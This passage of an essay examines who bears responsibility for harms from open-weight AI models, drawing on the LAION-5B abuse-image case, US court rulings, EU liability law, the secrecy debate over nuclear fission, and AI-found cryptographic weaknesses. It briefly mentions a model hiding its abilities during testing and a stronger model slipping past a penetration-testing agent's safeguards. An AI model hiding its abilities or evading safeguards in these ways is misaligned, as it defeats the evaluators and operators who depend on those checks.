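Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths is relative to a world in which nobody releases open models this capable and closed models have good safeguards. It is a joint assessment of such releases, not a comparison between one more release and the open models already available, so a developer can't use it to show that a tenth release would add almost nothing.

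### A rule for every developer

*Marginal risk is BS* argues that other people's recklessness does not excuse one's own. It gives the example of a laboratory that has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic and then learns that another laboratory is equally careless. This is a poor example to use against the marginal-risk test, because the first laboratory still adds almost a full percentage point to the monthly risk. It would pass the test only if the permitted increase were set far too high.

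The post's objection about cooperation is better. If the rule lets each of ten companies add a little risk, it permits the total. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines in turn, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. If none of the mines protects its workers, each can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, so a rule that accepts this excuse leaves workers unprotected at all five.

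This reply is consistent with the principle that decisions should depend on what they change. In the ten-release example, the last developer chooses between a yearly chance of 5.5 percent and one of 6 percent. Someone choosing a rule for all ten developers chooses between the moving baseline, which leads to 6 percent, and the fixed baseline, which leads to 2 percent if everyone obeys it. The choice of rule therefore changes the yearly chance by four percentage points, even though no single release changes it by more than half a point.

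Deciding which releases to allow is harder. Under the fixed baseline, the first two developers use up the permitted increase in risk, even if a later model would do more good. Joint assessment could reserve the increase for the most useful models, but somebody would have to compare them before any is released. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that developers at least stop judging open releases by comparison with earlier ones, since nobody can withdraw an open model if the total risk turns out to be too high.

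No common standard exists. One company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). A developer acting alone can't keep the yearly chance of an attack at 2 percent, but it can decide whether to add half a percentage point to it. If the attack would kill 10,000 people, that half point means 50 expected deaths a year. The benefits of the release would have to justify those deaths even though the added risk is below the one-point limit.

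## Shared tools and datasets, and how the law treats their suppliers

The hospital's attacker relied on other suppliers besides Model A's makers. He downloaded the model's weights from a model-hosting site and ran them with a free software library, and the makers had trained the model partly on a public dataset. None of these suppliers was thinking of hospitals, but the attacker could not have used the weights without a library to run them.

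Researchers and companies do much of their AI work with PyTorch, a free library that handles the arithmetic of training and running neural networks. If the attacker used it, it was a needed part of the attack, because the rest of what he had would not have run without it. PyTorch is also a needed part of a huge number of other harms, and of far more benefits. A hosting site such as Hugging Face is part of a harm only when somebody uses a file that came from it, and it can delete that file. Websites that make fake nude pictures of real women and girls are part of far fewer harms than PyTorch, but they do little else. San Francisco's city attorney sued to shut down a group of them in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

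### Electricity and calculus

PyTorch belongs to the sufficient set for the attack, as does the attacker's electricity. Calculus seems to belong too, since training involves calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. Although nobody supplies a mathematical truth, the work of the people who discovered calculus and taught it to Model A's makers also belongs to the set.

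The test can count a mathematics teacher as a contributor to a harm without blaming the teacher, because not everyone who contributes has to answer for the harm. But describing such a general supplier as having "contributed" is almost uninformative. The difference between a power company and an undressing site has to rest on something else, which could be how specific the product is to the harm, how easily the user could have replaced it, whether the supplier still controls it, or what the supplier knows about its use.

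How specific a tool is to a harmful use affects how much its supplier contributed to the harm, though not whether it did. Suppose, on Beebee and Kaiserman's measure, that the hospital attack had a probability of 0.01 given only the library, 0.3 given only the release of Model A, and 0.6 given only the attacker's decision. The library's share is then 0.01/0.91, or about 1 percent. An undressing site would have a much larger share in a fake nude, because it leaves its visitors almost nothing to do. Specificity also matters to responsibility, since someone who builds a tool with only one use should expect it to be used that way.

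How easily a supplier could be replaced is, by itself, a poor guide to its responsibility for harm. The attacker could have used another library, but PyTorch was still part of the attack, as Model A was. The undressing site has plenty of competitors, but that doesn't excuse running it. Electricity is very hard to replace, yet nobody wants to blame the power company. The availability of substitutes mainly affects what a supplier could achieve by refusing to supply.

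A supplier that keeps control of its product after release can contribute to harm a second time by failing to withdraw it. A hosting site, for example, can take down a model, and if it doesn't, its decision to leave the file up contributes to any harm that a later download leads to. PyTorch's maintainers, by contrast, can't disable the copies people already have. A supplier without control isn't responsible for failing to withdraw its product, but may still have to answer for releasing something it could never recall.

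Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, sorts precautions by who can take them. To guard against fake sexual images, for example, the original developer can screen the training data, a hosting site can refuse models tailored to make such images, and an app developer can add detection and a way to report abuse.

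A supplier's knowledge of misuse affects how responsible it is, but not how much it contributes to the harm. A model with its safeguards removed writes the same malware whether or not the company hosting it has read the complaints about it. But a company that has read them knows that a particular file is dangerous and can delete it. That makes it much more responsible than PyTorch's maintainers, who know only that some of their millions of users must be criminals.

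### LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, assembled LAION-5B in 2022 as an index of more than 5 billion links to pictures on the public web, each with a caption. It took the links from Common Crawl, a free index of the web. LAION didn't distribute the pictures, so anyone training a model on them had to download them from the original sites. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of the dataset.

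On December 20, 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of the dataset, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). Thiel compared *hashes*, or digital fingerprints, of the pictures with those of known images of child sexual abuse, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find more. The study found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

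LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the original against about 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and others from Thiel. LAION (2024) reported removing 2,236 links, and called this an upper limit on the number that led to abuse images because many of the links were probably dead. That limit covers only images those organisations already knew about, since hashes cannot match unreported images. LAION also dropped about 65 million entries that contained suspicious words and that a classifier had rated very likely unsafe.

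None of this changed the copies other people had made. LAION urged the people who held them to delete them or compare them with the new version, but could not make them do it. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* had warned that an open dataset is hard to clean or stop from spreading when no central authority hosts the data.

It also did not change the models that developers had already trained. One of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, stayed on Hugging Face until the company Runway took it down, the day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset. ABC News reported that Thiel called for the withdrawal of all such "tainted models". According to a case study from the child-safety group Thorn, which Partnership on AI (2024) published that November, models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular tools for making abuse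 images in dark-web communities.

LAION-5B as a whole contributed to those images, because the model learned to make pictures from it. It is less certain whether the illegal pictures in the dataset contributed much. A model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two, and Thiel did not claim that the illegal pictures greatly increased this ability. He thought they probably had some influence, especially where the same picture appeared many times and could teach the model what a particular victim looked like.

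Removing 2,236 links would therefore not stop a new model from producing such images. Keeping pictures of children apart from sexual material, as Partnership on AI recommends, would probably do more. LAION's stricter version of the dataset partly does this by leaving out most sexual images of any kind.

The children in the original pictures suffered a different harm, which didn't depend on any model. Anyone who downloaded all the linked pictures acquired illegal images of these children. LAION's contribution to this harm was much more specific, because its links led straight to the images.

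The fact that another group could have built a similar index from Common Crawl does little to excuse LAION, and it matters less than what LAION knew. 404 Media found messages showing that LAION's leaders had been aware since 2021 that such pictures might get into their datasets. LAION had tried to filter them out and had advised against using the data in commercial products. Developers largely ignored that advice, according to Knowing Machines, a research project on training data. LAION now recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web first get lists of hashes from child-protection organisations. It could have been expected to try this itself before the release, though it is unclear whether those organisations would have given their lists to a small research group in 2022.

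### Three Supreme Court cases

American courts have decided several times whether the supplier of a widely used product is liable for helping people who misuse it. *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), which the legal website Justia summarises, arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub in which a man acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms.

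The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Clarence Thomas addressed the worry about electricity in a passage that the blog Techdirt quotes. He observed that criminals also use mobile phones, email and the internet, and that people don't usually blame phone companies for drug deals arranged by phone. The platforms had treated ISIS like any other user. A company is liable for aiding and abetting only if it consciously takes part in a wrong to help it succeed.

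In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over guns that reached drug cartels. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, some of whom sold illegally to traffickers. The Supreme Court had little doubt that the manufacturers knew this was happening, but it ruled for them unanimously because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales they had helped with or shown that they favoured the dishonest dealers. According to Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that Mexico was really objecting to practices that legislatures had chosen not to ban.

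Music companies had much more detailed evidence in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Over about two years they sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. Sony said Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for this, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

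The Supreme Court reversed the decision in March 2026. It held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A plaintiff can show this intent only by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or that its service was tailored to infringement, meaning that it had no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough.

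Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought this rule too narrow. Under it, a provider could sell a connection without liability to a customer who admits that his last provider cut him off for years of piracy. Sotomayor would let courts infer intent from near-certain knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing the recipient will shoot a person with it. Cox didn't have that knowledge, because each notice identified only a connection, which a whole household or university might share.

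In the Cox case, the Court limited Cox's responsibility even though nobody disputed that the infringers had used its connections. The same reasoning would protect most developers of open-weight models from claims that they aided a crime, because they offer the model to everyone on the same terms, it has many lawful uses, and they rarely know who will misuse it. That reasoning would give much less protection to someone who strips a model's safeguards and advertises the result to hackers.

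The two approaches in Cox could lead to different results for a hosting site that has received repeated complaints about one model. Sotomayor's seems fairer here, because a site that knows exactly which file is dangerous should not be treated like one that knows nothing. But the majority's rule applies only to copyright, and none of the three decisions covers ordinary negligence. A victim who sues a developer for negligence does not have to prove that the developer wanted to help the criminal.

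### Google and Character.AI

The best-known case against an upstream supplier of AI concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. One founder, Noam Shazeer, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer. Garcia said the founders had developed the underlying model at Google, which had refused to release an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, because of safety concerns. She also said Google later supplied the app's computing power.

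In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the claims against Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). The court said that Google had not supplied a component of Character.AI's app if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. It compared this to an earlier case in which generic drug makers had copied the original manufacturer's label, which did not make that manufacturer a supplier of their products. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the app's design and helped to build it in, which could make Google liable as a component manufacturer.

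On the court's reasoning, researchers who publish a method do not become component suppliers just because a company uses it, even though the method is part of the product and contributes to any harm that depends on it. But the ruling came from one trial court applying Florida law, and other courts need not follow it.

The court also allowed the claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. Google's researchers had studied the dangers of its chatbot models, and the court thought this could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective. To show substantial help, Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its computing services to Character.AI's needs and that the app could not have existed without them. Twitter, by contrast, had offered ISIS the same service as everyone else. The court did not consider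 whether another cloud company could have supplied similar services to Character.AI.

At that stage the court had to treat Garcia's allegations as true. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Google or Character.AI might have fixed the earlier problems, and evidence of this could have changed the result. No jury heard such evidence. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle this case and similar ones in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

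### Open-source software under EU law

EU Directive 2024/2853 on defective products puts more weight on who sold the product. It covers products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

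The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Posting such software in a public repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. Charging for it is commercial, and so is supplying it in return for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

Suppose volunteers maintain a free library with a fault that makes it misplace decimal points. A company builds the library into its tool for checking prescriptions, and a patient receives ten times the right dose. Under the directive, the company is liable for the patient's injury and the volunteers are not, even though the fault came from their library. If the company had bought the library from another business, the patient could claim against both businesses. The fault contributes to the injury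 in the same way in both cases, but the directive places responsibility on those who brought the software to market.

How the exemption applies to open-weight models is less clear. A university that publishes a model for research probably qualifies, but a company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services may not, since the release is arguably part of its business.

### Licences and use policies

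Many developers try to limit misuse by contract. A *licence* grants permission to copy and modify a model, while an *acceptable use policy* lists prohibited uses. Of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, 85 percent had an explicit licence but only 21 percent had a use policy, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

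Even where a use policy exists, a developer may be unable to enforce it. American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that people could have found through a link but never agreed to. Common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 let people use the work for any purpose, which conflicts with a separate list of forbidden uses. It is also doubtful that copyright protects model weights, and a licence based on copyright has little force without that protection. Above all, the developer usually cannot see what people do with a downloaded model. A licence is also unlikely to deter someone who is willing to commit a serious crime.

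Use policies are more useful with people who intend to follow them. "Not for medical use" gives a company building a prescription checker the kind of clear warning that shifts responsibility to that company. A hosting site can also cite a policy when it removes a model. Chae and colleagues suggest making users acknowledge the safety information before they download anything, and writing the use policy into the licence.

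A policy against misuse may also help show that a developer did not intend it. Cox's contracts banned copyright infringement, and the Supreme Court noted that Cox had repeatedly discouraged it with warnings and suspensions. But a policy that bans malware does not show that the developer tested whether its model could write it.

In the EU, a use policy could expose the developer to liability. The directive exempts only software that anyone can freely use, modify and share, and a model with a list of forbidden uses may not qualify. If the directive applies, no licence clause can take away an injured person's right to compensation.

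## What researchers could foresee and what they owe

LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that abuse images might get into their datasets, which is a large part of the case against them. Under the *knowledge condition*, people are to blame for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, that their conduct risked causing it. Politi (2024), in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science*, lists this with two other usual conditions, that the person acted freely and that they meant to act as they did. None of the three requires anyone to have wanted the harm. It is difficult to judge what researchers should have known, because they often work on things that nobody yet understands.

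### Recklessness and negligence

*The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (Douglas 2003) takes the categories of recklessness and negligence from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A person is *reckless* if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and *negligent* if they create one without realising it but should have known. Suppose a man burns the brush off his field in a dry summer and the fire spreads to his neighbours' land. He was negligent if he never thought about how to control the fire, and reckless if he thought about it and didn't care. The damage is his fault in both cases. A risk can also be reasonable, as when a driver speeds through a city to get an injured person to hospital.

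Some scientists have claimed an exemption from these rules. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that understanding nature demands so much of people that they can't accept any restrictions on the work. Douglas replies that the value of knowledge doesn't justify every way of getting it. Nobody would allow chemical experiments on children, even if that were the best way to learn what the chemicals do.

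She also compares scientists with defence lawyers, who may keep quiet about a client's past crimes because other people in the justice system are responsible for uncovering them. Nobody has that role in science. An overseer who took over the duty to think about consequences would have to follow each project at every stage and have the power to change it, so scientists would lose the freedom the exemption was supposed to protect.

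Forge (2008), in *Outcomes of Scientific Research*, asks whether a scientist who wanted only to publish a paper can be responsible when others use it in a technology, an outcome he wasn't aiming at and may never have imagined. Forge rejects the view that pure research can do no harm because it only discovers truths. He argues that pure and applied research differ in their aims and settings but have the same content, as when a clockmaker relies on the law of the pendulum that Galileo studied. Physicists used Einstein's formula E = mc² to estimate the power of the atomic bomb, although, according to Forge, Einstein had thought it a peculiarity with no likely application. But Forge thinks that such highly theoretical work is a small part of science, so most researchers can't use Einstein's case to excuse themselves.

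Douglas's test is what a reasonable scientist would have foreseen. She thinks this is easier to establish than what an ordinary citizen would have foreseen, because scientists constantly discuss the implications of their work. Those discussions are a weaker guide if a whole field considers only the good implications. *From Model Performance to Claim* (Kou, 2024) cites an analysis of 100 machine-learning papers from leading conferences, only two of which mentioned possible negative effects. Physicists had a similar blind spot in 1939. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, everyone knew that a terrible bomb had become more likely, but few people thought hard about what followed from that. A fair standard would be what colleagues could readily have worked out, whether or not they usually bothered.

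### Foreseeing a kind of harm

It is enough that Model A's makers could foresee the kind of harm. They didn't need to foresee the attacker, the hospital or the date, just as the man who burned his field didn't need to know whose barn would catch fire.

Foreseeing a kind of harm should count against a researcher only if that kind was specific enough to give a careful person a reason to act differently. "Somebody might misuse this" is too broad, because it is also true of calculus and kitchen knives.

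In 2017 the inventors of the transformer had a translation system, and they could foresee that others would apply its design to other kinds of text, and to images and sound. They could also have read warnings about advanced AI, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), but those warnings applied to all AI research and gave no reason to be more careful with attention than with convolutions. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, July 2026), security specialists began to use language models in their work only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The inventors were neither reckless nor negligent, because to foresee the hospital attack they would have had to predict the benefits of scale, the training methods that turned a text predictor into an assistant, and the decision to give such systems away.

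A company that released a highly capable open-weight model in autumn 2026 knew far more. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and in July JadePuffer became the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out alone, as Happe and colleagues report. Intelligence agencies had warned that serious AI-enabled attacks might be months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about the same danger, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals among the expected targets.

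Suppose a company can test its model and knows what kind of harm the model could cause and who the likely victims are. If it releases the model without testing it, it is negligent. If tests reveal a serious danger, releasing the model is reckless unless the benefits justify the risk. When they do, the company is neither negligent nor reckless, even if someone later uses the model in an attack.

Much AI research falls between these two cases. Someone who publishes a slightly cheaper way to train models in 2026 knows that models can be dangerous, but so does everybody else, and the paper may help defenders as much as attackers. The authors should think about who gains most from it, and often they will reasonably decide to publish.

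Blame also applies to particular decisions, so the same person can be blameless for one and not for another. Noam Shazeer co-authored the transformer paper and later co-founded Character.AI, and what he could have foreseen has to be judged separately for each.

### Harms that emerge after release

Happe and colleagues study AI agents for penetration testing, in which a computer system's owner has someone try to break into it to find its weaknesses. Such an agent consists of a language model and a program that connects the model to hacking tools. In their thought experiment, the program's author includes the best available safeguards to keep the agent from attacking anything outside the agreed targets. Later, a user replaces the model with a stronger one, which gets around the safeguards. The program hasn't changed, and its author could not reasonably have predicted what the new model would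 do.

They call this an *emergent* harm, as opposed to a foreseeable one. The author still contributed to it, and may still have some duties that come with the role, but there is much less reason to blame the author. Blaming the author would mean judging the decision by knowledge that nobody had at the time.

This seems right for the case they describe, but real researchers will find it increasingly hard to claim that their own case is the same. The same paper reports that one penetration-testing agent became 16 to 25 times more successful with the models that came out around November 2025. Anyone who publishes such a program today can foresee that users will put a stronger model into it, even if nobody can say which safeguard will fail. Researchers who build these agents have often written that their prototypes were too weak for criminals to use, but a prototype that stays online for years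 may not remain weak.

Happe and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi's much stricter view that everyone whose actions contributed to a bad outcome is by default fully responsible for it, whatever they intended, although the default can be overridden. In the hospital attack, PyTorch's maintainers would by default be as responsible as the attacker. Happe and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to blame people who could neither foresee an outcome nor prevent it. Floridi's default is easier to accept as a rule about who should help to put things right.

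### Groups and their members

Hundreds of people may work on a released model without any one of them knowing enough to be at fault. For example, one engineer might know that the model can write working malware, while another knows that an afternoon's training removes its safeguards. The laboratory doesn't know that the release is dangerous until somebody puts the two facts together.

Politi argues that science's responsibilities fall primarily on organised research groups, not on individual scientists. Politi borrows the philosopher Stephanie Collins's account of such groups, in which members commit themselves to the group's decisions and carry them out, and the group has a procedure for making decisions that considers members' views without merely adding them up. A laboratory can meet these conditions, but the collection of everyone who has worked on neural networks can't, so it makes little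 sense to blame the whole field for an attack.

This could let individuals evade responsibility, as when an engineer says that safety was the safety team's job. Politi quotes Douglas's more recent view that freedom and responsibility must ultimately rest with the individual scientist.

Politi answers that members with no special task still have *membership duties*. At a minimum, they should check that the person with the task is doing it, and step in if not. At Model A's laboratory, an engineer who works on training speed need not test the model for malware, but should find out whether anybody has. How much more a member must do depends on their position. A chief scientist can stop a release, while a new employee may be able to do little except raise the matter repeatedly.

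This largely answers the objection. But Politi's theory is mainly about who should steer research towards good ends, and less about whom to blame afterwards. An employee who knowingly helps a laboratory ignore a serious danger is reckless by Douglas's standard, however the laboratory divides its tasks. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Williams-Jones suggests a practical way to divide the work, by asking who is in a position to notice a risk and what they can then do about it.

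### What a blameless contributor may owe

The inventors of the transformer did nothing wrong in 2017, yet they might reasonably feel that an attack on a hospital has more to do with them than with a stranger. Kou draws on the philosopher Trystan Goetze's idea of *moral entanglement*. People can have reason to answer for something that isn't their fault because of their connection to it, as parents do for their children's actions and citizens sometimes do for their country's. Entanglement comes in degrees, so Model A's makers are more entangled with the attack than the transformer's inventors, who are more entangled than an author whose method the model never used.

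Goetze's idea explains why a blameless person might owe something, but it doesn't settle what. Asking what the person can still do helps answer that. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, argues that responsibility for AI should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. A model's developer controls its training, testing and release. A hosting site controls its checks on files, a product builder controls what the system can reach, and users control deliberate misuse. Buytaert founded Drupal, a free program for running websites, and uses it as an example. Drupal's volunteers aren't responsible for a fraudster's website just because it runs on their code. But when somebody privately reports a security flaw, the volunteers control the repair, so they keep the flaw quiet until a fix is ready and then tell site owners to upgrade.

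Buytaert, a committed supporter of open models, accepts that the release of a dangerous open-weight model could be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control over it. He would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous.

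The inventors of a published design can still explain how it fails, warn people about uses they know are risky and help build defences. Model A's makers can do more. They know how easy its safeguards are to remove, and they can tell hospitals what sort of malware it writes and help them find the flaws that malware exploits.

AI models can greatly help developers find and fix security weaknesses. Happe and colleagues report that Mozilla recorded 423 security fixes in April 2026, when it was using Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its Firefox browser, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

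Unusable help can make things worse. About 15 percent of the security reports sent to the volunteers who maintain cURL, a networking tool that runs on billions of devices, used to be valid. In 2025 AI-written reports flooded in and the figure fell to 5 percent. The maintainers stopped paying rewards for reports in early 2026. Contributors who want to help with defence should therefore submit flaws they have checked, preferably with repairs, rather than many possible ones.

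Compensation is harder to justify. A blameless researcher probably doesn't owe the hospital the cost of its computers. A company that still earns money from the model has a better reason to contribute, since it benefits from a risk that somebody else bore.

### Testing before release

Douglas's favourite example of scientists who took consequences seriously comes from the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hans Bethe looked into it and, in Douglas's account, showed this was impossible.

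Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, sees the same pattern in the first nuclear test and OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4. The physicists who studied whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere thought it very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work highly desirable, and the test went ahead regardless. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, added that more research was needed, and released it.

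Häggström thinks the tests AI companies rely on are fundamentally inadequate. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A sufficiently capable model might also hide its abilities during testing. He concludes that developers should have to show that the risk is small before releasing anything.

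These objections apply mainly to tests that find nothing. If a model writes working malware in a test, its makers can no longer claim they didn't know it could, even if the test method is flawed. A test is therefore much better evidence that the makers knew of a danger than that a release is safe. A laboratory can't protect itself by not testing, either, because Feinberg counts wilful blindness to a risk as a form of negligence.

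### Fission, 1939 and 1940

Physicists saw the danger of nuclear fission within weeks of its discovery. They did not yet know whether uranium atoms release neutrons when they split, but those neutrons might split more atoms and start a chain reaction. On February 2, 1939, Leo Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls proposing that physicists in Britain, France and the United States discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if uranium did release neutrons.

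Szilard's colleagues disagreed about whether to publish. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to follow the majority. They then learned that Joliot's group had already published its results. Niels Bohr joined another attempt to withhold results that spring, and leading American and British physicists agreed to it. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the bomb project, Joliot refused, apparently because one American letter had gone to a journal before everyone had joined. Publication continued for about another year. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication. *Scientists with a Secret* (Weart, 1976) dates fairly complete self-censorship to more than a year after the first attempt.

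Later efforts to withhold results went better. In January 1941, Glenn Seaborg and colleagues submitted a paper on the element now called plutonium. In a letter reprinted in APS News (2024), the journal's editor offered the president of the American Physical Society the chance to stop such papers. The journal didn't print Seaborg's paper until 1946, after the war. Physicists in America also withheld a measurement showing that graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. A German measurement had wrongly suggested that it couldn't, and the German project used heavy water instead, though historians dispute how much this mattered.

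An attempt to keep nuclear fission research secret failed in 1939 because it needed every laboratory's agreement and one refused. By 1941 there was a war, and journals had a procedure for withholding papers. Secrecy then kept the results from Germany, but the United States still used them to build the atomic bomb.

### Cryptography, December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said in their joint statement (2026) that they had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They also said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer *post-quantum*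 standards, which rest on different mathematics, do not have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years early.

Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, so there was little reason to hide them.

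The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser defends this sort of distinction. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems that people rely on, particularly when they need time to repair them. But she separates caution about disclosing a discovery from slowing down research. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. She also doubts that anyone can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories, so legitimate researchers who slow down don't stop an adversary from finding the same thing. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies, which quote her approvingly, have their own reasons to oppose a slowdown.)

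The case supports her, because two companies found weaknesses independently, and a third could too. But her argument is stronger for studying cryptography than for building ever more capable models to do it. The weaknesses already existed, whereas a model that can find them is new, and somebody might steal it. If adversaries learn partly from what the leading laboratories do, a slower pace would also give defenders more time, even if it stopped nobody in the end.

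Secrecy caused problems within days. Before the announcement, rumours had spread that AI companies were withholding discoveries that would break encryption. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many of these rumours as unfounded. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled the markets. Secrecy also limits how many experts can check a result. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that anyone can run the attack on HAWK and see that it works, whereas a subtler attack often needs human experts to confirm that a proof shows what its authors think it shows.

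### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use. If she publishes it today, criminals will attack 50 of them before they can install a repair. If she tells the manufacturer privately and waits three months, most hospitals will have the repair by then, and criminals will attack only 5 after she publishes. There is some chance, p, that criminals already know about the flaw. If they do, they will attack 20 hospitals during the three months that could have protected themselves had she warned them. The expected number of attacks is 50 if she publishes now and

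5 + 20p

if she waits. That is at most 25, so waiting is better however likely it is that the criminals already know. Now suppose that the manufacturer does nothing. The 50 attacks still happen, three months later, and the expected total is 50 + 20p. The delay has protected nobody, and may have made things worse.

Withholding is therefore easiest to justify when somebody can use the delay to prepare a defence. This is true of the cryptographic weaknesses, because people can switch to an existing replacement. Drupal's volunteers work in the same way. The case for withholding a general method is weaker. Happe and colleagues observe that someone who writes an attack on one program can warn its maintainers, but someone who builds an agent that can attack anything has nobody in particular to warn. In 2017 there was nobody for the transformer's inventors to warn and no defence to prepare, so withholding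 their paper would not have made any hospital safer.

Restricted access, which Z.ai tried for two weeks with GLM-5.3, is a compromise for capable models. In early September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that it would at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If the testers find and repair flaws during that time, the public gets much of the benefit with less of the risk.

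The drawback of limiting access to trusted users is that the developer decides who counts as trusted. A small hospital is unlikely to qualify, and its attacker may have a model anyway. Filters also block defenders, as Hugging Face found in July. Open research and models give these defenders tools that nobody can withhold, and let outsiders check companies' claims about their own models.

These benefits are large enough that most AI research should stay open. The case for caution is strongest for the weights of models that exceed a danger threshold in their developers' own tests. A developer can restrict access at first and publish the weights six months later if the fears prove exaggerated, but it can't recall weights it has already published.
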